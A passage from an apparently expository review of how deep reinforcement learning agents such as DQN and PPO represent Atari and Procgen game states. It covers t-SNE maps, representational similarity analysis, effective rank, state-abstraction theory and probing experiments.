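One of the four later clusters consists of states in which a bug in the emulator lets the ball pass through the tunnel before the agent has fully cleared it. Their predicted value is as high as that of the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues take the separate cluster and its high value as a sign that the network represents the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels.

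Colouring the map by time also showed a weakness in the agent's play. With only a few bricks left, the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any, and the agent kept returning to the same states.

### Seaquest

The DQN scored about 5,000 points at Seaquest, against about 100,000 for human experts. Shooting an enemy brings points immediately, but divers bring points only when the submarine surfaces with six of them. Reward clipping also shrinks the large bonus for surfacing with all six. The agent never collected more than two divers and never visited the bottom third of the screen.

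The map nevertheless separates states by the number of divers on board and by oxygen level. Zahavy and colleagues mark the states with one diver and with two, those with oxygen below 5% and above 98%, and those in which the submarine is near the surface. The oxygen filters cover only the two extremes, so they are little evidence that the layer tracks the level precisely in between. However, a second map, coloured by remaining oxygen, shows the level falling along the agent's path to the surface.

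The predicted value followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. It did not rise when the agent had a diver on board or within reach. In one saliency map of a diver still in the water, the diver's pixels affected the prediction, but the agent shot at the diver as if it were an enemy. In another, the diver's pixels had no visible effect. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent did not understand what collecting a diver means.

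The agent's behaviour suggests that it had learned part of the rule. Without a diver, it rose towards the surface as its oxygen ran down but did not surface completely, which would have cost a life. With a diver, it kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low and then surfaced to refill. In another group of states, it surfaced while it still had plenty of oxygen. Since the agent acted differently with a diver on board, the diver probably changed the Q-values of individual actions, even though it did not raise the highest one.

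### Pacman

In the version of Pacman that Zahavy and colleagues used, the player clears a maze of small bricks worth 1 point each while avoiding two ghosts. Each corner has a bonus brick that is worth 5 points and briefly makes the ghosts harmless. The map divides clearly by the number of bricks left, and the states in each cluster share a specific brick pattern and player location.

The clusters also follow the agent's route. The agent collects the bonus brick at the bottom left, then the one at the top right, and finally those at the bottom right and top left. A histogram shows that it reaches each brick at a very specific time. Another cluster contains states in which the agent hides from the ghosts in the top-left corner. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned a location-based policy, much like the solution to a maze.

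A bonus box worth 100 points sometimes appears briefly. States with the box on screen form their own cluster, but their predicted value is low. The researchers attribute this to reward clipping, which reduced the box's reward during training to 1 point, the same as an ordinary brick.

Clipping explains why the box doesn't make the value high, but not fully why the value is lower than elsewhere. Even after clipping, the box offers an extra point that the agent can ignore, so its appearance should not make a situation worse. The low value may come from something that accompanies the box, such as fewer remaining bricks, or from errors in the Q-values. Comparing states with the same bricks and ghost positions, with and without the box, would distinguish between these explanations.

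### The beginning and end of a game

Terminal states, the last ones in an episode, occupy a single zone of the map in each game that Zahavy and colleagues checked. This fits the training target, which at the end of an episode contains only the final reward, and it also fits the pictures. In Seaquest, for example, the clusters near the end of an episode differ in how the destroyed submarine looks as it turns black and white, gives way to drops, and then disappears.

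Initial states also have their own zones, almost certainly because of the input format. At the start of a game, there aren't yet four pictures to stack, so the DQN software fills the missing places with zeros. The padding lasts for only three decisions. If the agent scores nothing in that time, the correct value for the first state should be 0.97 times the value three decisions later. Zahavy and colleagues report that the network gave initial states wrong values, and they suggest repeating the first picture instead of padding with zeros.

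The padding is not part of the game state, and no RAM label corresponds to it. Some of the structure in a DQN's final hidden layer can therefore come from input features unrelated to the game.

### Variables with and without support

For each map, the table lists the state variables for which the researchers describe a pattern and some of the game's variables for which they describe none.

| Game | Pattern on the map | No pattern described |
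|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | number of invaders left, through the predicted value | cannon position, shots, lives |
| Breakout | ball position and direction, presence of a tunnel, bricks left in the tunnel | paddle position, individual bricks elsewhere, lives |
| Seaquest | oxygen at its extremes, divers on board, closeness to the surface; number of enemies, through the predicted value | direction of movement, positions of individual enemies, lives |
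| Pacman | number and pattern of bricks left, player position, presence of the bonus box | ghost positions, whether the ghosts are harmless, lives |

Zahavy and colleagues had the data to colour the map by several entries in the last column, such as the paddle position in Breakout and the state of the ghosts in Pacman, but they described no pattern for them. This is not evidence that the layer lost these variables. The maps also reveal little about the printed score, although saliency maps suggest that the network's predictions depend on it.

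### The internal-model claim

Zahavy and colleagues drew conclusions of different strength from the same maps in two versions of their paper. In the 2016 conference version, they attributed the DQN's success to learning hierarchies of situations and behaviours, such as digging a tunnel and then keeping the ball above the wall. In the longer version, they mainly observed that a DQN learns an internal model of its game.

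Ben Zrihem and colleagues take the theoretical background for the stronger claim from the internal model principle in control theory, which they quote as "Every good key must be a model of the lock it opens". In Sontag's later mathematical version, a system that solves a control task must contain a part that can predict the task's dynamics. They argue that a DQN must therefore have learned such a model, and they identify it with the clusters on the t-SNE map and the transitions between them.

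The agent moves from each cluster to only a few others, and averaging the screens in a cluster usually gives a recognizable situation, such as the ball in one part of the Breakout screen. The researchers also used the cluster model to calculate which cluster the agent should move to next to collect the most reward. In most clusters, the agent tended to score higher in games where it made this move more often, so the clusters carry information about what leads to reward.

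The researchers computed the table of transitions themselves from recorded games. It describes how the game and the agent's policy move from one group of states to another, and the network need not contain such a table or be able to predict the next state. Almost any sensible grouping should also produce sparse transitions. In Breakout, for example, the ball can't get from the paddle to the top of the screen without crossing the space between them.

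An example from Zahavy and colleagues makes the problem clear. They applied their clustering method to a simple maze in which an agent must reach a ball and return. Clusters based on the agent's coordinates mixed the outward and return journeys, because the routes overlap. The researchers then wrote a rule that mirrored the coordinates once the agent had reached the ball:

$$\phi(x,y)=\begin{cases}(x,y) & \text{before reaching the ball}\\(2L-x,\,y) & \text{after reaching the ball}\end{cases}$$

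Here L is the width of the maze. In a maze 10 squares wide, an agent at x = 3 keeps the coordinate 3 on the way out but is given 17 on the way back. With the new coordinates, the clusters matched the agent's two behaviours. The method had found an orderly model of the task in a formula that cannot predict anything. Finding such a model in a DQN's activations therefore doesn't show that the DQN can predict its game.

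The example suggests a better question, which is whether the final hidden layer, like the formula, separates situations that look alike but call for different behaviour. The divers in Seaquest are one such case.

Mnih and colleagues describe the training algorithm as model-free, meaning that it never explicitly estimates how the game moves from one state to the next, but the network could still learn to do so implicitly. A direct test would look for predictions in the network's activations. The closest result is the Pong probe of He and colleagues, which partly recovered the ball's landing height from a standard DQN. They had no untrained network for comparison, so the result is weak evidence of a learned prediction.

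*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) also gives some evidence against the agent having a general model of the game. It trains a variant of DQN on Ms. Pac-Man and tests it in unfamiliar situations created through human play. In some of these, the agent failed to clear a remaining pellet or repeated sequences of actions from its training. An agent that could predict the results of its moves, and used those predictions, should have found the pellet. The result fits better with the fixed route on the Pacman map, although it comes from a modified network and selected examples.

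### Pixels, time and predicted value

Similar pixels can explain many of the clusters, even if the agents have no internal model of the game. States in the same Pacman cluster have the same brick pattern and player location, so they look alike. Seaquest's oxygen bar is on the screen, and it flickers in the low-oxygen clusters. The padded initial states look different from all other states in the game.

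Time within an episode explains some of the same patterns. Ben Zrihem and colleagues describe the clusters as located in time, and their time-aware clustering method tends to produce such clusters. In Pacman, the agent follows almost the same route in every game, so the time, the remaining bricks and the player's position change together. A map coloured by any of the three would look orderly even if the layer represented only one of them.

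Closeness in time can't explain every grouping on the maps, however. In Breakout, the agent returned to the same region of the map at different times when the ball was stuck in its fixed pattern. The pictures were nearly identical on each visit, so similar pixels explain the returns better than time does, but the returns aren't further evidence of an internal model.

The cluster from the emulator bug is harder to explain by pixels, since a ball just above the wall changes only a few pixels compared with one just below it. The predicted value could explain it, because states with different Q-values cannot be arbitrarily close in the final hidden layer. If the output weights for an action have length 2 and its Q-values in two states differ by 6, the activations must be at least 3 apart. A ball above the wall soon destroys many bricks, and the agent had received this reward during training.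 Learning the correct value was enough to separate the bug states from ordinary digging, so the agent did not need to know how the ball got there.

This argument implies that states with different values must be apart, but not that states with the same value must be close. So if the Space Invaders screens with different bunkers are also close in the original activations, that is a real finding, because neither their pixels nor their values required them to be close.

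The divers in Seaquest are the best evidence on these maps that the layer encodes more than the general look of the screen and its predicted value. Only a few pixels show a diver on board, and having one doesn't raise the value. Closeness in time could also explain the result, because a diver stays on board until the submarine surfaces, so the states with a diver come from unbroken stretches of play. Comparing states from separate playthroughs, matched for oxygen and position, would test this.

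Few studies of this kind compare trained networks with untrained ones. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) does so for robot policies that pick up an object, using PCA plots of hidden activations from three successful episodes, with the points coloured by reward. The untrained network showed about as much structure as the trained one when the policy received compact encoded inputs, but less when it received images. Training therefore plausibly creates much of the structure in image-based agents, although both the task and the networks differed from those of an Atari DQN.

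### Fixed scenes and generated levels

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, raise a more basic objection to the Atari maps. Atari games with fixed scenes can't show whether a network's clusters are semantic, grouping states by what is happening instead of by how the screen looks, because the same situation nearly always comes with nearly the same picture. In Breakout, for example, every tunnel on the left runs through the same wall in the same place.

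Zhang and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels, so that the same kind of event can occur in different surroundings. They trained their agents with PPO, which is not a value-based method. They also replaced t-SNE, which they criticize because its maps change with the number of states and the random seed.

In its place, they built a module into the agent that works during training. It reduces the network's features to a point on a plane and assigns that point to the nearest entry in a learned list of codes, each of which defines a cluster. The agent then combines the code with the original features to choose its action. A control factor keeps the module's influence small at first and increases it as learning progresses.

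The resulting clusters corresponded to events such as making small jumps or touching a mushroom. In Ninja, a platform game, the same clusters recurred across three episodes. The clusters stayed well separated when the researchers halved the number of states or changed the random seed, while t-SNE gave fragmented maps. Human raters judged whether the states in a cluster showed the same skill, whether they matched the written description, and whether the clusters helped them understand the agent's decisions. Their average ratings ranged from about 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. In the games, the agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents.

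Because the levels vary, these results are better evidence of semantic clusters than the Atari maps are. But the module helps choose actions, so it could also help create the organization it displays. The clusters also have names like "making small jumps", which describe behaviour, and a PPO agent would obviously benefit from grouping states that call for the same action. A DQN must also predict future reward, so it would need different Q-values for two jumps with very different expected rewards. The Procgen results therefore don't show that a value-based agent would form the same clusters, or that the Breakout and Seaquest clusters were semantic.

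## Comparing a network's layers with hand-labelled game state

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures whether moments that differ a lot in the game are also far apart in a layer's activations. It gives a number calculated from the original activations, whereas with a t-SNE map readers have to judge by eye whether the layer's organization follows the game.

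### From distances to a correlation

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the experimenter picks a set of game moments and computes the distance between the layer's activations for every pair. The experimenter then computes distances between the same pairs using a list of labelled variables, and correlates the two sets of distances. No unit has to correspond to a variable, and the order of the units doesn't matter, so RSA can compare layers of different sizes and separately trained networks.

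This example uses three moments of Pong, each described by the standardized heights of the ball and the player's paddle. Moment A is (−1, −1), B is (−1, 0) and C is (1, 1). A layer of four units outputs (2, 2, 0, 0) for A, (2, 1, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 2, 2) for C. The displayed score is the same in A and C but different in B.

| Pair | Distance between labels | Distance in the layer | Changed pixels |
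|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 30 |
| B and C | 2.24 | 1.71 | 40 |
| A and C | 2.83 | 2.00 | 20 |

The label distances are ordinary straight-line distances. The layer distances are 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two lists of activations. Since the two scales differ, only the order of the pairs matters, and Spearman's correlation compares the orders:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

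Here m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The three pairs have the same order by layer distance as by label distance, so ρ is 1. By pixel distance, A and C are the closest pair because their scores match, and ρ is −0.5.

### Three DQNs on frames from human play

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) applied RSA to standard DQNs in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*. Six people played Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro in a brain scanner, for an hour and a half per game. The researchers then ran the frames through networks they had trained separately for each game. Layers 1 to 3 are the convolutions and layer 4 is the final hidden layer. The Pong network was strong, averaging 17.2, but according to the paper's supplement, the Space Invaders network averaged only 910 points, against 1,976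 for the original DQN.

For Pong, the researchers used code that located the objects in each image to get six variables: the ball's x and y positions, its two velocities, and the positions of both paddles. They left out pairs of frames from the same day because those frames might have been similar for unrelated reasons.

The label distances correlated with distances in layer 3 (0.53) and layer 4 (0.55), but hardly at all with distances between the raw pixels (0.058). Layer 1 still resembled the pixels, with a correlation of 0.9. Cross and colleagues conclude that the later layers reorganize the input around the game's objects.

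The pixel correlation is so low partly because pixel distance stops growing once the ball has moved by more than its own width, so a short move and a long one look equally large. A unit in layer 3 covers a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, and a ball that moves slightly stays within many of the same patches. Even an untrained network might therefore match the labels better than the pixels do. The study has no untrained network for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.058 to 0.55 came from learning. It does include an autoencoder trained without reward, and the distances in its layer were moderately similar to those in the DQN.

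A correlation of 0.55 also doesn't show which variables the layer represents. If all six vary independently and have the same distribution, the squared distances in a layer that encodes k of them perfectly and ignores the others correlate with those of the full list at √(k/6), which is 0.58 for k = 2. A layer that represented only the two paddles could therefore score about as high as the DQN's final hidden layer. The calculation is rough, since the study used ranks and Pong paddles tend to follow the ball, but it shows why a separate RSA for each variable would be more informative.

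In Space Invaders, layer 1 correlated with the pixels at 0.91 and the final hidden layer at −0.16. The final hidden layer therefore groups moments by something other than their overall look, which fits the map by Mnih and colleagues that placed some very different screens close together. But the researchers who measured these correlations had no labelled variables for this game, and a layer that had lost most of the game state would also stop resembling the pixels. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the final hidden layer represents the game state.

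In Enduro, all four layers had similar distances. Cross and colleagues suggest that the interesting differences might lie within layers rather than between them, so they examined single filters.

### Information in single filters

Unlike a correlation, mutual information also captures relations that are not linear:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If a filter is active in every night frame and no day frame, and half the frames show night, the mutual information between its activity and the time of day is ln 2, or about 0.69. If its activity is unrelated to the time of day, the mutual information is 0.

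Enduro's colours change as the game passes through sun, snow, dusk, night, fog and sunrise, which the researchers call weather. The weather had a mutual information of 1.81 with itself, which is the maximum possible, and 1.70 with the direction in which the pixels vary most, so it explains much of how the screen looks. Its mutual information with whether people steered left or right was 0. In Space Invaders, the number of invaders left had a mutual information of 1.52 with the direction in which the pixels vary most and only 0.07 with the players' movements.

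Cross and colleagues treated both variables as nuisances that a good representation should ignore. They measured how much each of the 64 filters in layer 3 revealed about them, averaging the mutual information over the filter's 49 outputs, one for each position on a 7 × 7 grid. They report that most filters still carried information about the nuisances. The third convolutional layer had not discarded the weather, even though the weather made no difference to steering. This might also explain why Enduro's layers looked so alike, because a variable that dominates the distances in every layer makes the layers similar.

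Variables count as nuisances based on the players' movements rather than the return. The number of invaders, for example, barely helps in choosing which way to move, but it is a strong guide to how many points are available soon, so representing it would help a DQN estimate the return.

One Enduro filter detected cars and the sides of the road, while another detected the printed score. When a player has passed enough cars, flags appear on the scoreboard and the game gives no more reward until the next day. Cross and colleagues found that the network predicted zero reward once the flags appeared. They pasted the same scoreboard into every Enduro frame to prevent this, so their Enduro results cannot show how the layers represent a changing score.

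In Pong, the filters that best predicted the players' brain activity also carried the most information about the ball and paddles. This measure of information can compare filters, but it doesn't show how precisely a whole layer represents an object. Averaging over a filter's 49 outputs can hide that it is informative in only one part of the screen, and measuring outputs one at a time misses information that only a combination of them carries.

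### Value-based agents and PPO under the same analysis

RSA can also compare learning algorithms. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a DQN and a PPO agent to find the goal in a branching maze. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

The researchers compared pairs of positions that were equivalent by symmetry, meaning that relabelling the directions turned one into the other, with pairs that shared the same best action. The DQN's activations were similar for equivalent positions but not for positions that shared only a best action, and PPO's showed the opposite pattern. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent, so the groups overlapped too little to explain this result.

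DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently. To separate this from the effect of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, which estimates values like DQN but learns only from its current behaviour like PPO. Its activations showed the same pattern as DQN's. This is good evidence that the difference comes from learning values rather than from the source of the data, at least in a small maze.

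The effect in Pong was much weaker. The researchers compared existing DQN and PPO agents' activations for game screens and for the same screens flipped top to bottom. The DQN's activations for a screen and its mirror image were only slightly more similar than those for random pairs, and PPO showed no such effect. A DQN can't give mirrored screens identical activations in its final hidden layer, because the Q-values of "up" and "down" have to swap. The Pong result is therefore only modest evidence that value-based agents organize their features differently, but it is a reason not to assume that PPO's low probe scores apply to DQN.

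### Similar distances and poor exact values

A layer can match the labels well in RSA and still do badly on a probe for exact values. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be at any of 160 heights, and the layer records only which of 16 ten-pixel bands it is in. The distances between moments hardly change, so RSA gives nearly the same result as for exact heights. A regression from the bands to the heights would have an R² of 0.996, but a probe that has to predict the exact height can be right only one time in ten.

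In Pong, the DQN's RSA correlation of 0.55 and the PPO agent's F1 of 0.09 would be compatible even if both came from the same agent, because RSA measures the overall arrangement of moments, while the F1 score measures how precisely a probe can recover single variables.

A variable that barely shifts a layer's activations has almost no effect on the distances between them, which both representational similarity analysis (RSA) and t-SNE use. A linear probe may still recover that variable perfectly, so a low RSA correlation is not evidence that the layer has lost it.

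A successful probe also does not mean that a variable is easy to learn from. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* compares two sets of features for a 4 × 4 grid world, both of which encode the agent's position. A linear learner failed to find a good route when the features of different positions had an average correlation of 0.89, but succeeded when the average was −0.07.

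### Counting the directions a layer uses

RSA needs labels, but effective rank needs only the activations. It measures how many independent directions they use. To compute it, a researcher stacks the activations for many states into a table Φ, with one row per state and one column per unit. The singular values of Φ, written σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the smallest number of directions that accounts for 99% of the total:

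$$\text{srank}(\Phi)=\min\Big\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j}\ge 0.99\Big\}$$

If a layer of four units has singular values of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first two directions account for 90% of the total and the first three for 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3.

Other papers use different formulas under the same or similar names. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of PPO agents, tracks three of them side by side. For the four-unit layer, assuming that its activations average zero, they give these results:

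| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| srank | directions needed for 99% of the total | 3 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 2.5 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.5 |

Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

The effective rank can also differ from the number of state variables a layer represents. If ten units each respond to the ball in a different tenth of the screen, they use ten directions for one variable. A low rank does limit how many independent variables a linear regression can recover from a layer's main directions, but the weak directions that make up the last 1% might still hold others.

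### Effective rank in value-based agents

Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs on fixed recordings of Atari play (offline learning). By the end of training, only 20 to 100 of the final hidden layer's 512 directions were active. In ordinary training, where the agent plays as it learns, that number fell faster when the network made more updates per step of play. Rainbow behaved similarly.

A further experiment suggests that the rank collapse comes from the way a DQN learns. A DQN's training targets come partly from its own earlier predictions, which is called bootstrapping. When the researchers trained a network on the returns that actually followed each state, the rank did not collapse, even though that network was also learning to predict return. The collapse is therefore not direct evidence that a value network discards whatever doesn't help it predict return.

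Rank is a poor guide to how well an agent plays. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) found that higher rank went with better scores when only a few training settings varied. With a wider range of settings, the relation disappeared, and some agents with a collapsed rank had top scores. Replacing the rectifier with another activation function, tanh, raised the rank by about 67 directions on average, and a tenfold lower learning rate reduced it by about 54. Because technical choices affect rank this much, it is risky to interpret one agent's rank as a property of the game.

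The rank also changed during training. In offline DQNs with rectifiers, Gulcehre and colleagues saw it drop early, sometimes below 10, then rise as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some runs it later collapsed again as many units stopped responding to any input, and the score often collapsed too. Probing the same network at different points in training could therefore give considerably different results.

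Studies from 2025 don't all find low ranks. According to *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the effective rank of a DQN playing a miniature version of Breakout rose from about 107 to about 119, out of a possible 128. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) measured every hidden layer of PQN, a value-based relative of DQN that learns from many games in parallel instead of from stored play. Rank fell most clearly in the deeper convolutional layers, and fewer than 8% of the units in the final hidden layer were dead. Any loss of information in a value network's final hidden layer may therefore have begun in the convolutional layers.

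In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) directly varied the number of available directions. They trained PQN on five Atari games with a fixed projection that reduced the 512 activations to k numbers before the network computed its Q-values. The table gives one value of k at which the agent did worse than the ordinary network and one at which it did as well.

| Game | Too few directions | Enough directions |
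|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone | 4 | 8 |
| Name This Game | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix | 8 | 128 |
| Q\*bert | 8 | 128 |

The Double Dunk score is weak evidence of how much of the game state an agent needs to play basketball well. After the projection, the network rescales the k numbers to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With one number, the output is always 0, so the agent gets no information about the game. With two, the output preserves almost nothing except which number is larger. An agent that matches the ordinary network with so little information is probably following a very simple strategy.

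The larger values are more informative, and suggest that a PQN agent can play Phoenix or Q\*bert at its usual level with a quarter of the directions in its final hidden layer. But the whole network learned with the projection in place, so it could arrange its features to fit. The experiment measures how many directions are enough for the score. An ordinary agent may use more and keep information that its score doesn't depend on.

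## Deciding whether a missing variable was irrelevant to return

If a probe fails to recover a state variable from a trained DQN, the variable may have been unnecessary for predicting return, but a low probe score can also have other causes. To tell these cases apart, a researcher first has to know which differences between game states a value network can ignore.

### Merging states with equal Q-values

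A state abstraction is a function φ that sorts game states into groups and treats all the states in a group alike. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five types. The one closest to a DQN merges two states only if every action has the same Q-value in both:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

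Q\* stands for the true Q-values under perfect play, which a DQN estimates. The table lists the five types from finest to coarsest, as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates them.

| What merged states have in common | Does the best policy always survive? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each other group, for every action | yes |
| Q-values of every action under every policy | yes |
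| Q-values of every action under perfect play | yes |
| The best action and its Q-value | yes |
| The best action only | no |

According to Li and colleagues, an abstraction that satisfies one row also satisfies every row below it. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) reports an exception between the first row and the second. For example, two Breakout states that differ only in the printed score have the same future under the same actions, but a policy that moves left on even scores and right on odd ones would earn different returns from them. The exception does not affect Q-values under perfect play, so it matters little for a DQN.

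Merging states that have the same Q-values can remove nearly all the distinctions between them. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) gives an example with two actions whose Q-values are always 0 or 1, so the states fall into at most four groups, however many there are. Atari returns take many more values, so exact ties are rarer.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies the idea to neural networks by treating the hidden features as the abstraction and the remaining layers as the value estimate. On this view, the final hidden layer of a DQN with correct Q-values can merge two states only if their Q-values are equal, but it may also keep such states distinct.

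Real networks make errors, so a DQN might also merge states with slightly different Q-values. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and merged states differ by at most ε in every Q-value, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in return. With a DQN's discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε, which reaches the largest possible return of 100 when ε is only 0.005. The bound is too weak to show which small differences a DQN can safely ignore.

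The training loss is a better guide. Suppose a variable has two equally common values and shifts a Q-value by δ. A network that ignores the variable can do no better than predict the midpoint, which adds δ²/4 to the mean squared error. The increase is 0.25 for a shift of 1, but 0.0001 for a shift of 0.02. Relevance to return is therefore a matter of degree, and training does little to make a network represent a variable that barely changes the return.

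### Relevance to value and relevance to action

A variable can matter for predicting the return without mattering for the choice of action. Walsh, Li and Littman illustrate this in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* using a small grid world with four variables: the agent's x and y coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the colour for a penalty that grows with the current colour, or raise the counter for a fixed penalty of 1.

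A variable is irrelevant to an abstraction if ignoring it never merges two states that the abstraction keeps apart. (The paper prints "relevant" for this condition, presumably by mistake.) These are the variables that each abstraction needs in the grid world:

| What the abstraction preserves | Variables it needs |
|---|---|
| Q-values of every action | x, y, colour |
| The best action and its Q-value | x, y |
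| The best action only | x |

The colour changes only the Q-value of an action that a perfect agent never takes. Training a DQN on this task would still encourage it to represent the colour, but only weakly if it rarely takes that action, because each training example corrects just the Q-value of the action taken.

The number of invaders in Space Invaders is a more familiar case. It strongly affects how many points are available soon, and the DQN's predicted value followed it on the map by Mnih and colleagues, but Cross and colleagues found it almost unrelated to which way people moved. Invented Q-values show how both can be true:

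| Invaders left | Q-value of dodging a shot | Q-value of staying put | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Losing 18 invaders lowers both Q-values by 3 but leaves the advantage of dodging at 1. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) describes variables like this, which help predict value but not the difference between actions. A DQN has to represent the number of invaders to get its Q-values right, while a network that only chooses actions can ignore it. PPO needs the number for its value estimate but may not need it for its action probabilities.

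Rainbow is convenient for testing this because it has separate hidden layers for the value and for the advantage of each action. The number of invaders should be easy to decode from the value layer. The advantage layer is less likely to represent it, because it is less useful for comparing actions.

### Spare directions in the final hidden layer

The theory sets a minimum for what a DQN must represent, and the final hidden layer has room for far more. The output layer computes

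$$Q=Wh+b$$

where h is the list of 512 activations, b is a list of constants and W has one row of 512 weights per action. The Q-values depend on h only through these rows. With Breakout's four actions, there are at least 508 independent directions in which h can change without changing any Q-value. With all 18 Atari actions there are still at least 494.

An example with two hidden units and a single action shows what this means for probing. Suppose the return in a simplified Breakout depends only on whether the tunnel is open, which is worth 1 point. The player may also have a spare life, but training episodes end at each death, so the spare life doesn't affect the return. Both networks in the table compute the Q-value from the two units' activations, h₁ and h₂, as (h₁ + h₂)/2 − 2.

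| Tunnel open | Spare life | Network A: h₁, h₂ | Network B: h₁, h₂ | Q-value in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| no | yes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| yes | no | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 1 |

Both networks predict the return with zero loss, so the loss can't distinguish between them. A linear probe can read the spare life from network A as (h₁ − h₂)/2, but not from network B.

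If network A's activations encoded the spare life when training began, training might never remove it. The two units have equal output weights, so while both stay active and those weights stay fixed, plain gradient descent changes their incoming weights by equal amounts, and h₁ − h₂ stays the same for every screen. In a real DQN, the output weights also change and units switch on and off, so an unneeded variable may fade or become clearer by accident. A probe can therefore succeed on an irrelevant variable even if the network learned only to predict return.

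The final layer can also lose a variable that does matter. In Pong, suppose the Q-values depended only on the gap between the ball's height and the paddle's. A layer that encoded only this gap would support perfect Q-values, but the gap wouldn't determine either height. If the two heights varied independently and equally widely, the best linear probe for the ball's height would have an R² of 0.5. A researcher should therefore also probe for the gap and probe the convolutional layers before concluding that an agent failed to learn about the ball.

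### Comparing relevant and irrelevant variables

The theory suggests a test of whether a DQN selectively drops variables that don't affect return. A researcher can sort the labeled RAM variables by how much they affect return, probe the trained network for all of them, and check whether the probes recover the relevant variables more accurately than the irrelevant ones.

Returns should be measured in the emulator rather than estimated from the agent's own Q-values, because a network that has lost a variable gives the same Q-values whatever the variable's value. The researcher saves a game state and makes a copy with one variable changed to another legal value. From each version, the agent plays on many times after each possible first action. If the average returns differ by more than chance would explain for at least one action, the variable is return-relevant for that agent. Rewards and episode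 endings should follow the training rules, since clipping rewards and ending episodes at each death can make a variable that affects the game score irrelevant to the training return.

Comparing the trained network's scores alone would be misleading, because some variables are much easier to decode than others. These invented scores show the problem:

| Variable | Return-relevant | Untrained network | Trained DQN | Change |
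|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball height | yes | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Lives | no | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

Training made the ball easier to decode than it was in a random network, and made the number of lives, the irrelevant variable, harder to decode. The trained DQN's raw scores don't show this, because they are higher for lives than for the ball until the random-network baseline is subtracted. The same pattern across many variables would be good evidence of selective compression. If scores fell by similar amounts for relevant and irrelevant variables, a general fault such as inactive units would be more likely. If scores rose for both, training would have made the game state easier to decode whether or not it mattered for return.

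Even with the baseline, the two groups may differ in other ways, since relevant variables often describe small moving objects and irrelevant ones are often shown as large digits. A cleaner experiment would train two sets of DQNs on the same game, one with episodes that end at each death and one with episodes that end only at game over, and probe both for lives. The pixels and labels would be the same, and only the effect of a lost life on the return would differ. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for DQN or Rainbow, and the 22-game PPO results can't replace it because they don't include scores for individual variables.

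### Three active units in Pong

The most striking evidence for compression comes from Norton's expert Pong player, a PPO agent with only three of 64 units active in the layer above its frozen random filters.

Norton tested the active units by setting others to zero. Another agent with three active units played a game that randomly repeated some actions. Setting its 61 inactive units to zero barely changed its average score, from +15.2 to +14.8. Setting the three active units to zero lowered the score to −21, the worst possible. That drop was inevitable because the later layers no longer received any information about the screen.

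In the expert agent, two of the three units differed clearly depending on whether the agent moved up, moved down or stayed still. The third barely differed between actions but had a correlation of 0.52 with value, so Norton describes it as a value encoder. Yet removing it cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4. A PPO agent's value estimate doesn't choose its actions, so the unit must have affected the action probabilities in combination with the other two. Testing units or variables one at a time can therefore make a relevant one look irrelevant to action.

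A small nonlinear network predicted value from the three units with an R² of 0.993, while a linear regression on any single unit reached at most 0.27. If the value is the agent's own estimate, the 0.993 is unsurprising, because the agent computes that estimate from the same three units.

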